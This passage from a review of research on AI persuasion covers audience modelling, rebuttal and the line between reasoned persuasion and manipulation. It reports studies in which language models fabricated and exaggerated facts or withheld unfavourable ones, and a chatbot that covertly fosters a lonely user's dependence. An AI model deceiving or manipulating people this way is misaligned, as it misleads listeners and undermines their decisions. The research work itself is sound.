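It is less clear that the persuader needed to understand its listener in detail. A version trained with the counterclaims but no attitudes averaged 11.9, which is below plain RL, so a list of likely objections did not help by itself. A version trained with the listener's true attitudes averaged 19.4, hardly more than the 19.2 for predicted ones. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictor is reliable. But its test results imply that its errors were typically two steps on the five-point scale, such as predicting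 "partly agree" for a listener that partly disagreed. If such rough estimates work as well as true attitudes, the persuader may need only a general idea of which objections keep the listener from agreeing. Neither version tests this properly. A better control would give the persuader attitudes from someone else's conversation.

ToMAP's advantage over plain RL grew with the length of the conversation. When each side spoke ten times, the persuader trained with plain RL stopped making progress after the early turns, and ToMAP finished 10.6 points ahead. The plain RL persuader also became more repetitive as training went on. Having three objections to choose from gives a persuader more to talk about, which would help even if the predicted attitudes were only roughly right.

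### Objections are not the same as accepted premises

ToMAP's record of the listener contains mostly claims that count against the persuader's own. The prompt introduces them as claims the opponent might hold, adds "DO NOT accept these claims!", and says the persuader may refute them when it needs to. The flood barrier argument, by contrast, began with a principle the listener held and showed him what followed from it. ToMAP helps a persuader decide which objection to answer, but it doesn't look for statements the listener accepts that would support the conclusion.

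The instruction can also be a bad one, for example when it lumps a fact together with debatable opinions. The vice president is first in line to succeed the president, so a persuader arguing against the office should grant that and argue that the succession could work in some other way.

By GPT-4o's labels of the tactics in each argument, the trained model, ToMAP, appealed to common ground, made concessions and answered objections in advance more often than the base model. It relied less on rhetorical devices and appeals to what other people think. So the reward for changing the listener's mind seems to have encouraged the model to argue somewhat more from shared premises, though nobody asked it to. The labels don't show whether the listener actually shared those premises, since a model can write "we both want" before a claim the listener rejects.

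### Planning an argument around an imagined audience

*ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) comes closer to arguing from premises the audience accepts, because it records the audience's values as well as their objections. It runs existing models through a sequence of prompts and web searches instead of training one, and it writes a single article for a reader who can't reply.

ARGUS first has a language model describe the audience in two parts. The first part lists the positions the audience probably holds, the belief or motive behind each, and the themes likely to stir the audience's emotions. The second lists the audience's values in ordinary phrases, such as "desire for personal safety", and suggests how to reconcile the article's position with them. A planner then divides the article into subtopics. For each subtopic, it chooses whether to rely on logic, emotion, credibility or evidence, writes down the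 main claims, searches for evidence where needed, and notes the objection to answer there. Another model call writes the article, and a final stage finds and revises its weakest features.

In one example, ARGUS argues that autonomous cars have safety algorithms. It predicts that sceptics regard "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase, so the article first defines one as software designed to detect danger and reduce harm, then points to features such as automatic braking. Hu credits the audience model with this ordering. Starting with the definition answers the objection directly, but it also makes the claim nearly true by definition. A reader who worried instead that the software can't cope with unfamiliar situations, which is also on ARGUS's list of likely beliefs, might accept the definition and remain just as worried.

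GPT-5.4 compared ARGUS with four simpler methods, including planning before drafting and having two copies of the model debate each other. Each method ran on three underlying models and three collections of topics. ARGUS had the highest rating from these pairwise comparisons in all nine combinations. Hu also had GPT-5.4 play a sceptical reader and score from 1 to 10 how much each article changed its view.

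| Underlying model | ARGUS | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.88 | 7.46 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 6.52 | 5.80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.75 | 7.55 |

ARGUS leads in all three comparisons, but by less than half a point in two of them. Three human annotators who ranked articles on 30 propositions also liked ARGUS best. However, they judged overall persuasiveness, and Hu warns that people easily confuse a persuasive argument with one they already agree with.

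The audience model seems to have contributed less than the rest of the system. Hu removed the audience model, the planner and the final revision in turn, and every removal made the articles worse. Removing the revision did the most damage, and removing the audience model did the least. In the pairwise comparisons, ARGUS also had its largest leads on iDebate, a collection of short abstract propositions that contain almost no information about a particular reader. In the sceptic's scores, however, the gains were clearer on ChangeMyView, where people explain their opinions at length. Still, much of the advantage probably comes from careful planning and editing, which would improve an argument for any reader.

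### Does tailoring do the persuading?

A 2025 study of political persuasion led by Hackenburg found that personalising a model's arguments had only a small effect. Evidence from ordinary online arguments is also weaker than it first appears. In the ChangeMyView data, the coefficient that Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh report implies about 32% lower odds of a delta for each standard deviation of extra distance between the values the two sides expressed over a whole conversation. Distance in the opening exchange was not detectably related to success, and distance between the poster's values and those the commenter usually expressed elsewhere was associated with only 8% lower odds.

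The length of the conversations could also explain the stronger association. Threads that earned a delta averaged 3.8 comments, and the others averaged 2.6. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh did not control for length, because it may be part of how people come to agree. But people who are already warming to an argument tend to keep talking, and they may express more shared values as they do. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh also compared commenters who had earned at least three deltas with commenters who had earned none. The successful commenters were no closer, on average, to the values of the people they argued with. If matching values were the main skill in persuasion, one would expect a difference.

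Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested the question more directly with a game in which a persuader sometimes has to know the listener to win. The two discuss three policy proposals, X, Y and Z. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener doesn't know four of them. The persuader wants the listener to choose X. The listener starts out preferring Z and would prefer Y if he knew everything. He will choose X only if he learns two particular effects of the four and doesn't learn the other two.

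Telling the listener everything therefore fails, and so, usually, does telling him facts at random. If a persuader names *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of success is

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of having named both helpful ones, given that. The chance of doing both is highest at *n* = 6, where it is only 7.5%. A persuader that does much better must be choosing its facts based partly on what the listener knows and wants. It sees this information on screen in the "revealed" condition, but has to ask for it or infer it in the "hidden" condition.

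OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, and human persuaders both played against three sorts of listener.

| Experiment and listener | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a program with fixed values | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| 2: people acting out assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| 3: people with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

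The listener in the first experiment is a program that answers questions truthfully, volunteers no information and changes its choice only when new facts favour another proposal. When o3 could not see what was in the listener's mind, it did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions per game than the human persuaders did (4.7 against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5).

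Against people, o3 kept presenting facts but almost stopped asking questions. It averaged 0.4 questions a game in the hidden condition of the second experiment, yet won about half its games. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program from the first experiment, given the same facts, would have made the choice o3 argued for in only 2% of those games. So o3 must have been persuading people in some way that the program was built to ignore.

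Some of the difference has innocent explanations. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, whereas a person could go along with the persuader and lose nothing. People also volunteered what they knew and wanted, so o3 didn't have to ask. Given what they had heard, their choices were never worse than the program's. In the third experiment, o3 could also try to change what people valued. In one conversation, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which gives a listener who cares about safety a reason to want looser controls.

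The experiments with people are small. In both, the researchers discarded more than 40% of the games because the listener's opening choice didn't fit his values, whether assigned or inferred from a survey. The 94% comes from 18 games, and o3's improvement from the hidden to the revealed condition in that experiment was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed the exclusions. Its lead over human persuaders in the hidden conditions of experiments 2 and 3 could easily be due to chance. A newer model might also ask better questions. But the failure in the first experiment is based on about 200 games, and the same group found it with o1, an earlier OpenAI model, too.

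o3's success rate against the program rose from 6% to 65% once it could see what the program knew and wanted, so knowing the listener does make a difference, although the paper's title could suggest otherwise. o3 used this information well when it was given but was poor at getting it. That fits the ToMAP results, where a separate classifier supplied the listener's attitudes and the trained persuader used them. It also suggests that rewarding a persuader turn by turn is a mistake, because asking questions is the skill that most needs practice.

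Tailoring probably matters more when the listener checks claims carefully. Only the right facts could persuade the program, so a persuader had to find out which facts those were. The human listeners were less strict, and a steady supply of plausible information was often enough to persuade them. Training a persuader only on less strict listeners gives it little incentive to learn about them.

### What the rewards leave out

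In the game, a persuader can also use true, acceptable premises and still lead someone to a worse choice. Every effect o3 disclosed could be accurate, and the listener could accept each one for good reasons, but he would have preferred Y if he had also heard the effects o3 left out. In the second experiment, listeners earned a dollar whenever they picked the best proposal for their assigned values, and they averaged nine cents.

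ToMAP's reward has a similar gap, because it depends on whether the listener moves towards the claim and hardly at all on how. Suppose the persuader tells the opponent of the flood barrier, "You agree that the town has a duty to its poorest residents." He doesn't agree, but he lets it pass and becomes a little more favourable. The persuader gets the same reward as if it had used a principle he held. The listener's opposition in training also comes from a prompt, so there may be no settled premises behind it. ARGUS has a version of this problem. Hu acknowledges that its audience model is plausible rather than verified, and a model that revises an article to suit an imagined reader can't discover that the real reader thinks differently.

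These systems also don't test whether the persuader believes the premises it argues from. ToMAP's prompt forbids unverified information, but no part of its reward depends on following that rule. ARGUS improves on this by searching for evidence and scoring its drafts for factual accuracy. But Hu found that when the assigned position contradicts the evidence, further revision can't supply the missing support. Searching for facts also wouldn't detect a persuader presenting a listener's values as its own.

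Both checks would be fairly easy to add. A trainer could ask the listener about each premise before the persuader relies on it, much as Han and colleagues asked about individual counterclaims to train their predictor. The trainer could also ask the persuader whether it agrees with the premise in a new conversation, where it has no position to defend.

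## What makes an argument withstand rebuttal

An argument withstands rebuttal if its conclusion still has enough support after a listener has raised his objections. He can take back a premise he granted earlier once he sees where it leads, accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows, or bring up something the persuader left out.

### Three ways to attack an argument

Walton calls an attack on a premise "undermining", an attack on the inference "undercutting" and an attack on the conclusion "rebuttal", according to *Audience-Aware Argument Generation* (Alshomary, 2023). In ordinary use, "rebuttal" covers all three. The flood-barrier argument, in which a £3 million barrier prevents a £10 million flood that comes once every 20 years on average, is open to all three kinds of attack.

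- Denying a premise: "The last flood cost £6 million, not £10 million."
- Breaking the inference: "Half the damage comes from drains backing up, and a barrier on the river won't stop that." The listener accepts the cost of floods and how often they come, but denies that the barrier would save the whole loss.
- Supporting the opposite conclusion: "The town would have to close its library to pay for the barrier." He leaves the arithmetic alone and gives a reason not to build.

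These attacks need different answers. Denying a premise or breaking the inference removes support for the barrier but doesn't show that the town shouldn't build it, so the persuader can repair the argument or find another. The library objection leaves the argument intact but adds a reason against building the barrier. More flood statistics won't answer it, because the listener has already accepted them. The persuader has to show that the library could stay open, or that the barrier matters more.

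### Conceding a point

Suppose the persuader checks the council's accounts and finds that the last flood did cost £6 million. A good reply concedes this at once and redoes the sum:

- Expected loss per year: £6m ÷ 20 = £0.3m
- Years for the barrier to pay for itself: £3m ÷ £0.3m = 10

If the barrier lasts 30 years, the conclusion stands. The persuader can also tell the listener how wrong the figure would have to be to change the conclusion. Over 30 years the barrier must save £0.1 million a year to repay its cost, so the case fails only if a flood would cost less than £2 million. The listener then knows which corrections could change the conclusion.

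He may then bring up the drains. If they mean the barrier prevents only half the damage of a £6 million flood, it saves £0.15 million a year and takes 20 years to pay for itself. If it also costs £50,000 a year to maintain, the net saving falls to £0.1 million a year and the barrier takes its entire 30-year life to break even. None of the three corrections defeats the argument alone, but together they eliminate the barrier's net benefit. A persuader that concedes each one as a detail, without adding up their effects, can end up defending a conclusion that its concessions no longer support.

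A concession also binds the persuader. In Hamblin's terms, the £6 million figure goes into its commitment store, so a listener with a transcript can object if the persuader returns to £10 million three turns later.

### Why a weak argument can lower belief

A persuader that is losing a debate may add whatever other arguments it can find, which can make it less persuasive. Social psychologists call it the "boomerang effect" when a weak argument for something turns people against it. Bhui and Gershman (2020), in *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, credit one explanation to Harris, Corner and Hahn. Listeners expect a well-informed speaker to give the best evidence she has, so if they hear only weak evidence, they can infer that nothing better exists.

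Bayes' rule shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a listener initially gives a claim a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. He thinks a strong argument exists with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, and that the persuader would use it if it existed. He hears only a weak argument, which he would be 1.5 times as likely to hear if the claim were true as if it were false.

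- Effect of not hearing a strong argument: (1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 0.2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.29
- New odds: 1 × 0.29 × 1.5 ≈ 0.43
- New belief: 0.43 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 0.30

The weak argument alone would have raised his belief to 0.60. The missing strong one brings it down to 0.30. (The sum assumes that the weak argument is equally good evidence whether or not a strong one exists.)

How far the listener's belief falls depends on what he expects of the persuader. If he thinks the persuader would have found and used a strong argument only half the time, his belief ends at 0.51, slightly higher than it began. A weak argument lowers his belief once he puts that probability above about 56%. Someone who supposes that a language model has read everything written on flood defences will put it much higher, so a weak argument may reduce his belief more when it comes from a model than when it comes from a neighbour.

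The persuader can also explain why the better evidence is missing. If the council has never surveyed the river, nobody has a proper estimate of the flood risk, and the persuader's failure to give one isn't evidence for or against the barrier. A listener who believes this explanation should move to 0.60 after all.

### Raising the objection first

A persuader can raise an objection before the audience does. A one-sided message about the flood barrier mentions only the savings, while a two-sided message also mentions that taxes will rise this year. The two-sided message may leave that objection unanswered or respond to it, for example by showing that the barrier's cost per year, spread over 30 years, is less than the yearly flood damage.

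In *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* (1991), Allen found that messages that raised an objection and refuted it persuaded people better than messages that ignored objections, which in turn did better than messages that mentioned an objection and left it unanswered. Allen, Hale and colleagues had found the same order in an experiment with 17 messages, reported in *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990). Daniel O'Keefe found it again in a larger meta-analysis in 1999, and he gives the figures in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Compared with ignoring the other side, refuting it had an average correlation of 0.08 with persuasion across 42 studies, and mentioning it without refuting it had an average correlation of −0.05 across 65 studies.

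Allen read his results as support for the discounting hypothesis, which predicts that two-sided messages will persuade better than one-sided ones. But that prediction doesn't explain why messages that raised objections without answering them persuaded less than messages that raised none. O'Keefe offers the simplest explanation, which is that a speaker who states an objection and doesn't answer it has given her audience a reason to disagree with her.

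These effects are small. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how far people are persuaded. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including sidedness, and found that the average correlation for a typical choice was about 0.10. Their prediction intervals, which estimate the range of results to expect in the next study, generally included both gains and losses. So a persuader that answers the main objection will do slightly better on average but may do worse in any particular conversation.

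Whether a reply answers an objection depends on what else the listener believes. Admitting a weakness, for example, helps more when the listener can see a believable reason why it doesn't count. Bhui and Gershman tested a slogan modelled on one from the car rental firm Avis, which admitted to being number two in its market and said that it therefore tried harder. They expected the admission to work when customers could attribute the leader's popularity to something other than quality. Some participants read that richer firms could advertise more, while others read that both firms advertised about equally. The share who said the slogan made them more likely to choose the number-two firm was 10 percentage points lower in the group that read about equal advertising.

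### Where good argument and effective argument agree

Theorists of argument recommend several practices that also seem to persuade, including refuting objections. O'Keefe's 2002 paper compares their recommendations with the experimental evidence, drawing on his own meta-analyses.

| Practice | Studies | Average correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the conclusion outright | 17 | 0.10 |
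| Making the conclusion or recommendation more specific | 18 | 0.10 |
| Naming the sources of the evidence | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out the supporting argument | 18 | 0.14 |

On average, the explicit messages were more persuasive, even though each openly stated premise gives listeners something else to disagree with, and a conclusion they reach by themselves might seem more like their own. The studies of sources mostly used good ones, so they don't show that citing a poor source helps. They also compared one prepared message with another, so they can't show what a determined opponent would do with the extra points to attack.

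People who think harder about a message become more sensitive to the quality of its arguments. O'Keefe points out that a speaker with good arguments should therefore welcome scrutiny, while a speaker with poor ones has a reason to discourage it. However, much of the research defines a strong argument by its effects, which weakens the finding. Bhui and Gershman quote one standard definition, under which an argument is strong if people who think about it have mostly favourable thoughts. Under that definition, we would expect strong arguments to do well with people who think about them.

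### Where they part

O'Keefe considered harder cases in *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006). Patients think better of an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% mortality rate, although the risk is the same. A doctor who wants a patient to accept the operation can therefore cite the survival rate without saying anything false. O'Keefe notes that there is little evidence on whether, when patients hear both figures, one cancels out the effect of the other.

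O'Keefe also considers risks that people overestimate. Some studies suggest that people think smoking is more dangerous than it is, and that those who rate the danger higher are less likely to smoke. An anti-smoking campaigner who corrected the error might therefore lead more people to smoke. O'Keefe leaves open whether the campaigner must correct the error or only avoid repeating it.

An audience that can answer back has some protection in both cases. A patient can restate 90% survival as 10% mortality, and a smoker can look up the real figures. Once he does, the campaigner's argument loses whatever strength it drew from his mistake, and he may trust her less about the rest. But the patient has to notice that the wording is influencing him, and O'Keefe observes that people generally don't, so being able to reply gives him little protection against it.

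### How a sceptical audience can force disclosure

A listener can also learn from what a persuader leaves out. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, if the listener can check the evidence and is sceptical enough, a persuader may have to reveal evidence it would rather hide. He and John Roberts developed the idea in 1986.

Suppose an engineer has graded the design of the flood barrier from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with every grade equally likely beforehand. The persuader has the engineer's report and wants the listener to think the grade is as high as possible. It can show the listener the report or say nothing, but it can't forge a report.

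- If the persuader never showed the report, the listener would guess the average grade, 3. With a 4 or a 5, it does better to show the report.
- Silence then means a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. With a 3, the persuader now does better to show it.
- Silence then means 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so a persuader with a 2 shows it too.
- Only a persuader with a 1 has nothing to gain, and the listener reads silence as a 1.

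Economists call this process unravelling. It requires the listener to know that the persuader has the report and which way the persuader wants to push him. The persuader must be able to show the report with little effort or expense, and the listener must be able to trust it once he sees it. The listener must also infer that a withheld report would hurt the persuader's case. Milgrom and Roberts argued that when a listener is too naive to infer this, competition between parties with opposed interests can still bring the facts out.

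Doubt about whether the report exists is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose the persuader has one only half the time. When it says nothing, the listener can't tell a bad grade from a missing report. If persuaders with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet, the average grade behind a silence is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.6

where 0.5 is the chance of having no report and 0.2 the chance of having one with a 1 or a 2. A persuader with a 3 still shows its report, but one with a 2 gains by hiding it, because the listener will assume something better. The weakest designs can now pass for slightly below average.

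### Persuaders who face checks

Most real listeners can check some claims but not others, and checking takes time. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this situation with a game in which five language models play both sides. The persuader might be a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. It has 12 or 24 facts about its case, each with a value from 0 to 4, at most half of which are checkable. The persuader chooses which facts to state and what to say about them, with a small penalty for each claim, and adds a short statement in its own words. The listener makes a limited number of checks, two to four in the 12-fact games, then estimates the value of every fact.

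The persuader does well if the listener gets some of the facts right and overestimates others. If a fully reliable check contradicts any of its claims, it gets no reward for persuasion in that game, and its claims still reduce its score.

This penalty makes lying about checkable facts a poor bet. Suppose the persuader makes claims about all six checkable facts and the listener checks three at random with reliable tools. A single lie goes undetected half the time, so it would have to double the persuader's gain to break even. Two lies both go undetected only one time in five. In practice, lies were more likely to go undetected than this, because the listeners didn't choose at random and some of the tools were unreliable.

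The models lied anyway, some much more than others. In the table below for the 12-fact games, fabrication means misstating checkable facts, exaggeration means misstating uncheckable ones, and omission measures how much the persuader left out. All three measures weight facts by how much they matter to the persuader.

| Persuader | Fabrication | Exaggeration | Omission | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
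| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Models that fabricated more did not score much higher. GPT-5 mini fabricated a fifth as much as Grok and scored the same. GPT-4.1 mini, which fabricated nothing, finished 0.06 behind the leader on a scale from −1 to 1. In the 24-fact games, listeners caught Kimi's fabrications more often, and Grok overtook it. The five models differ in many ways besides honesty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fabrication, but it gives no sign that a persuader needs to fabricate to do well against a listener who checks.

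Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pair of players, with Grok as the persuader and GPT-5 mini as the listener. When they removed all checks and made claims free, Grok fabricated and exaggerated far more. When they let the listener see the truth about any fact Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped fabricating and began leaving out the unfavourable facts. The listener's estimates were most accurate under this last rule and least accurate with no checks.

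By Milgrom's reasoning, a listener should assume the worst about such omissions, but the models hardly did. In the 24-fact games, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini estimated the facts a persuader had left out at almost exactly their average values, so the persuader had little to lose by omitting them. Some omissions were innocent, since every claim carried a penalty, and a listener who always assumed the worst would often have been wrong.

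Listeners can improve without retraining, though. Mahmud and colleagues told Grok, playing the listener, how often the most successful listeners checked each kind of claim and how many checks they used. In the 24-fact games, Grok's average payoff rose by 6.5% and its spending on checks fell by almost a fifth.

### Learning to answer objections from examples

The most direct way to teach a model to handle objections is supervised fine-tuning on arguments between people. The ChangeMyView forum is a natural source of such arguments.

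Alshomary used such data to teach models to attack weak premises. Commenters on the forum often quote the sentence they are about to dispute, which gives a model thousands of examples of premises that somebody thought worth attacking. His system first identifies an argument's weak premises and main point, then uses them to write its reply, and he found that this made the replies more effective. A persuader can also use this skill to find a weak premise in its own draft and repair it before the listener attacks it. The quotations are imperfect training data, however, because a commenter may quote a sentence that is careless or easy to mock even though the argument would survive without it.

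Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SAD*, assembled a much larger collection of whole conversations: 392,822 dialogues from ChangeMyView on 20,619 topics, averaging 3.7 turns each. Annotators marked whether each message supported or opposed the topic, and which of five strategies it used: question, causality, example, analogy or plain statement. A model learns to write the next message from the topic, the conversation so far, the side it must take and, optionally, a strategy.

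They trained two small models on the collection, either by supervised fine-tuning or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. GPT-4.1 then scored how persuasive the models' outputs were, and five graduate students with debating experience rated 100 examples on a scale from 1 to 3. These are the scores for models that received a strategy in the prompt.

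| Model | GPT-4.1: no training | GPT-4.1: supervised | GPT-4.1: DPO | Students: no training | Students: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.83 | 2.31 | 2.89 | 1.46 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.72 | 3.04 | 3.97 | 1.59 | 2.24 |

Supervised training made both models less persuasive by GPT-4.1's scores. The models probably learned to write like typical forum commenters, who are not especially good at arguing. DPO then raised their scores to slightly above where they started. The students saw a much larger improvement from DPO than GPT-4.1's scores showed, but neither assessment measured whether anyone's belief changed.

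The five strategies also capture little about rebuttal. A message labelled "example" might refute the objection, change the subject or repeat an earlier point, and there is no label for conceding. A dataset designed to teach rebuttal would record which premise or step each objection attacks and whether the reply answers it. It would include replies in which the speaker accepts the £6 million figure and redoes the calculation, and others in which the speaker gives up the conclusion because the calculation no longer supports it. Forum arguments rarely include the last kind, because people who are losing can stop replying.

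### How a model should argue with a capable audience

When listeners can check and answer a model's claims, the model should usually make its best argument, name its sources and leave out weaker arguments. If its best argument is weak, it should explain why nothing better is available. This is honest, and it makes the model more persuasive to a listener who notices what is missing.

The model should also raise the main objection itself when it has an answer. The meta-analyses suggest that mentioning an objection without answering it makes a message somewhat less persuasive, but they compared prepared messages. In a conversation, a capable listener is likely to find the objection anyway, and may then wonder what else the model left out. So it is more sensible for the model to admit an objection it can't answer and explain why the conclusion still holds, as the persuader could with the library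 if the town needed the barrier badly enough. If the conclusion doesn't hold, the model should withdraw it or settle for a weaker one.

When the listener corrects a fact, such as the cost of a flood, the model should check the correction before accepting it, because the listener can also be wrong. A model that gave way to every challenge would be agreeable but useless.

Self-interest gives a persuader reason to follow most of this advice, but not to be honest about facts the listener can't check. In the 12-fact games, Kimi, Grok and GPT-5 mini all distorted the uncheckable facts more than the checkable ones, and the rules gave them no reason to stop. Similarly, a car buyer can ask for the service record but has to take the seller's word for how gently she drove. A trainer who wants a persuader to be honest about uncheckable facts too will have to penalise false claims directly, using the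 true answers that the listener never sees.

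## Reasoned persuasion and manipulation told apart

A model trained with a penalty for every false claim could still mislead people. It might leave out a fact the listener needs, or frighten them with a true story about something that almost never happens.

Reasoned persuasion influences a listener by giving him reasons and evidence he can examine, while manipulation influences him by deceiving him or by bypassing or impairing his reasoning. Both definitions concern what actually changed his mind, so a lie he ignored was only an attempt at manipulation. One conversation can contain both, and some influence is neither, such as an open bribe offered without any argument.

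Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the definition above borrows from several of their accounts, because each of them gets some case wrong.

### Accounts of manipulation

On one view, manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it, though it expresses doubt that such advertisements work. Taken literally, this criterion is too narrow. A mother who makes her son feel guilty about spending Christmas elsewhere gives him something to weigh in his decision, yet guilt trips are a standard example of manipulation. If "bypassing" instead covers any influence that isn't rational, the criterion is too broad. Wearing a suit to a job interview would then count as manipulation, since the suit is weak evidence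 of what the candidate is usually like.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence in *Online Manipulation* (2018). In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that the manipulator targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. The definition fits a chatbot with an undisclosed aim. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that secretly tries to make a lonely user depend on it. He can read all of its advice but doesn't know the purpose behind it. The definition fails to cover a teenager who nags his parents for a phone, because he hides neither his method nor his aim.

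The philosopher Robert Noggle treats manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake. In 1996, he proposed that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. This explains how Iago manipulates Othello but not nagging, which need not give anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle's 2025 version, the Mistake Account, therefore also counts acting against one's better judgement as a mistake. A nagged parent might buy a child a phone while still thinking it a bad idea. The account has trouble when giving in is sensible. Suppose a man's friend threatens to end their friendship unless he signs a petition, and he correctly decides that the friendship is worth a signature. He has made no mistake, but most people would call this emotional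 blackmail.

These accounts mostly describe people, who have intentions. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, instead define manipulative outputs of a model by the mechanism through which they persuade. Such an output must meet three conditions:

- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change the user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
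- It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts), or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decision-making.

A rationally persuasive output meets the first condition by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Neither definition mentions the model's intentions, so nobody has to establish them. But a model might quote an outdated figure for flood damage with no indication that it was wrong. On a plain reading, that output is manipulative because it misrepresents information in a way likely to worsen the listener's decision, though we would call a person who did the same merely mistaken. El-Sayed and colleagues also admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client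 about his body in the same conversation.

Google DeepMind adopted a version of this approach in March 2026. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their ability to reason, either by exploiting heuristics and biases or by misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion has transparent goals, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Because manipulation must be deliberate under this definition, honest mistakes don't count, but the classification again depends on the model's intentions.

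Some persuasion fits neither of the two DeepMind definitions. In one condition of DeepMind's experiments, a model had a covert goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. If it pursued that goal using only accurate and relevant reasons, this would be neither rational persuasion, because the goal was hidden, nor manipulation, because the methods were sound.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm in how someone is influenced from any harm in the outcome. On their view, manipulating someone into getting a vaccination that is good for him still harms him, because it doesn't respect his ability to decide. But showing that an act was manipulative doesn't settle whether it was wrong on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most philosophers think manipulation can sometimes be justified, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

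### Hard cases

**An emotional appeal that fits the facts.** Suppose the persuader alarms the listener with a true story about a woman of 80 who spent the last flood on her kitchen table, waiting for a boat. Since the danger is real, his alarm may help him understand it, and El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good deliberation takes relevant emotions into account. Noggle judges such an appeal by whether the emotion suits the situation. A single vivid story can make a flood seem more likely than it is, so the persuader should say in the same message that floods come about once every 20 years. If the listener is still alarmed knowing this, his alarm suits the danger, and the appeal is reasoned persuasion.

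**True but selected evidence.** Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a speaker who argues sincerely, with true premises, for a conclusion she thinks is justified. She withholds a fact that the listener would probably count against the conclusion, because she thinks it would mislead him. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" if the listener has no compelling reason to expect it. It fails Breakey's sunlight test because it works only if the listener doesn't know about it.

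Suppose the persuader has read that blocked drains cause some of the town's flooding, but dismisses this as a distraction and leaves it out. Each fact it does mention is accurate and relevant, so the argument seems to fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion, unless "misrepresenting information" covers a misleading overall picture. It should, since the listener ends up deceived about how strong the case is.

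Breakey allows some exceptions. A speaker with little time may keep to her best points, although this excuse weakens as the conversation goes on. Salespeople and politicians may also present one side, because people expect them to. A model that presents itself as an impartial adviser can't use this second exception, but a persuader can if it tells listeners that it is arguing for an assigned position, because they then know to look elsewhere for the other side.

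**A premise the speaker secretly rejects.** In the earlier example, a speaker thought that only danger to life justified flood defences, but she told a thrifty listener that, "as we both know", the savings justified them. The philosopher Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator offers reasons she knows to be bad as if they were good, which fits this speaker. Other philosophers think it matters whether the reason really is bad, not whether the speaker thinks so. On their view, she manipulates the listener only if he is wrong to value savings.

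Both answers leave out what changed the listener's mind. If he worked through the sum and would have accepted it from anyone, the speaker deceived him about herself, but the deception did not persuade him. If he was persuaded because she seemed to think as he does, she manipulated him. A trainer could tell these cases apart by having the persuader tell some listeners that it disagrees with them, then comparing how far their beliefs shift with how far the other listeners' do.

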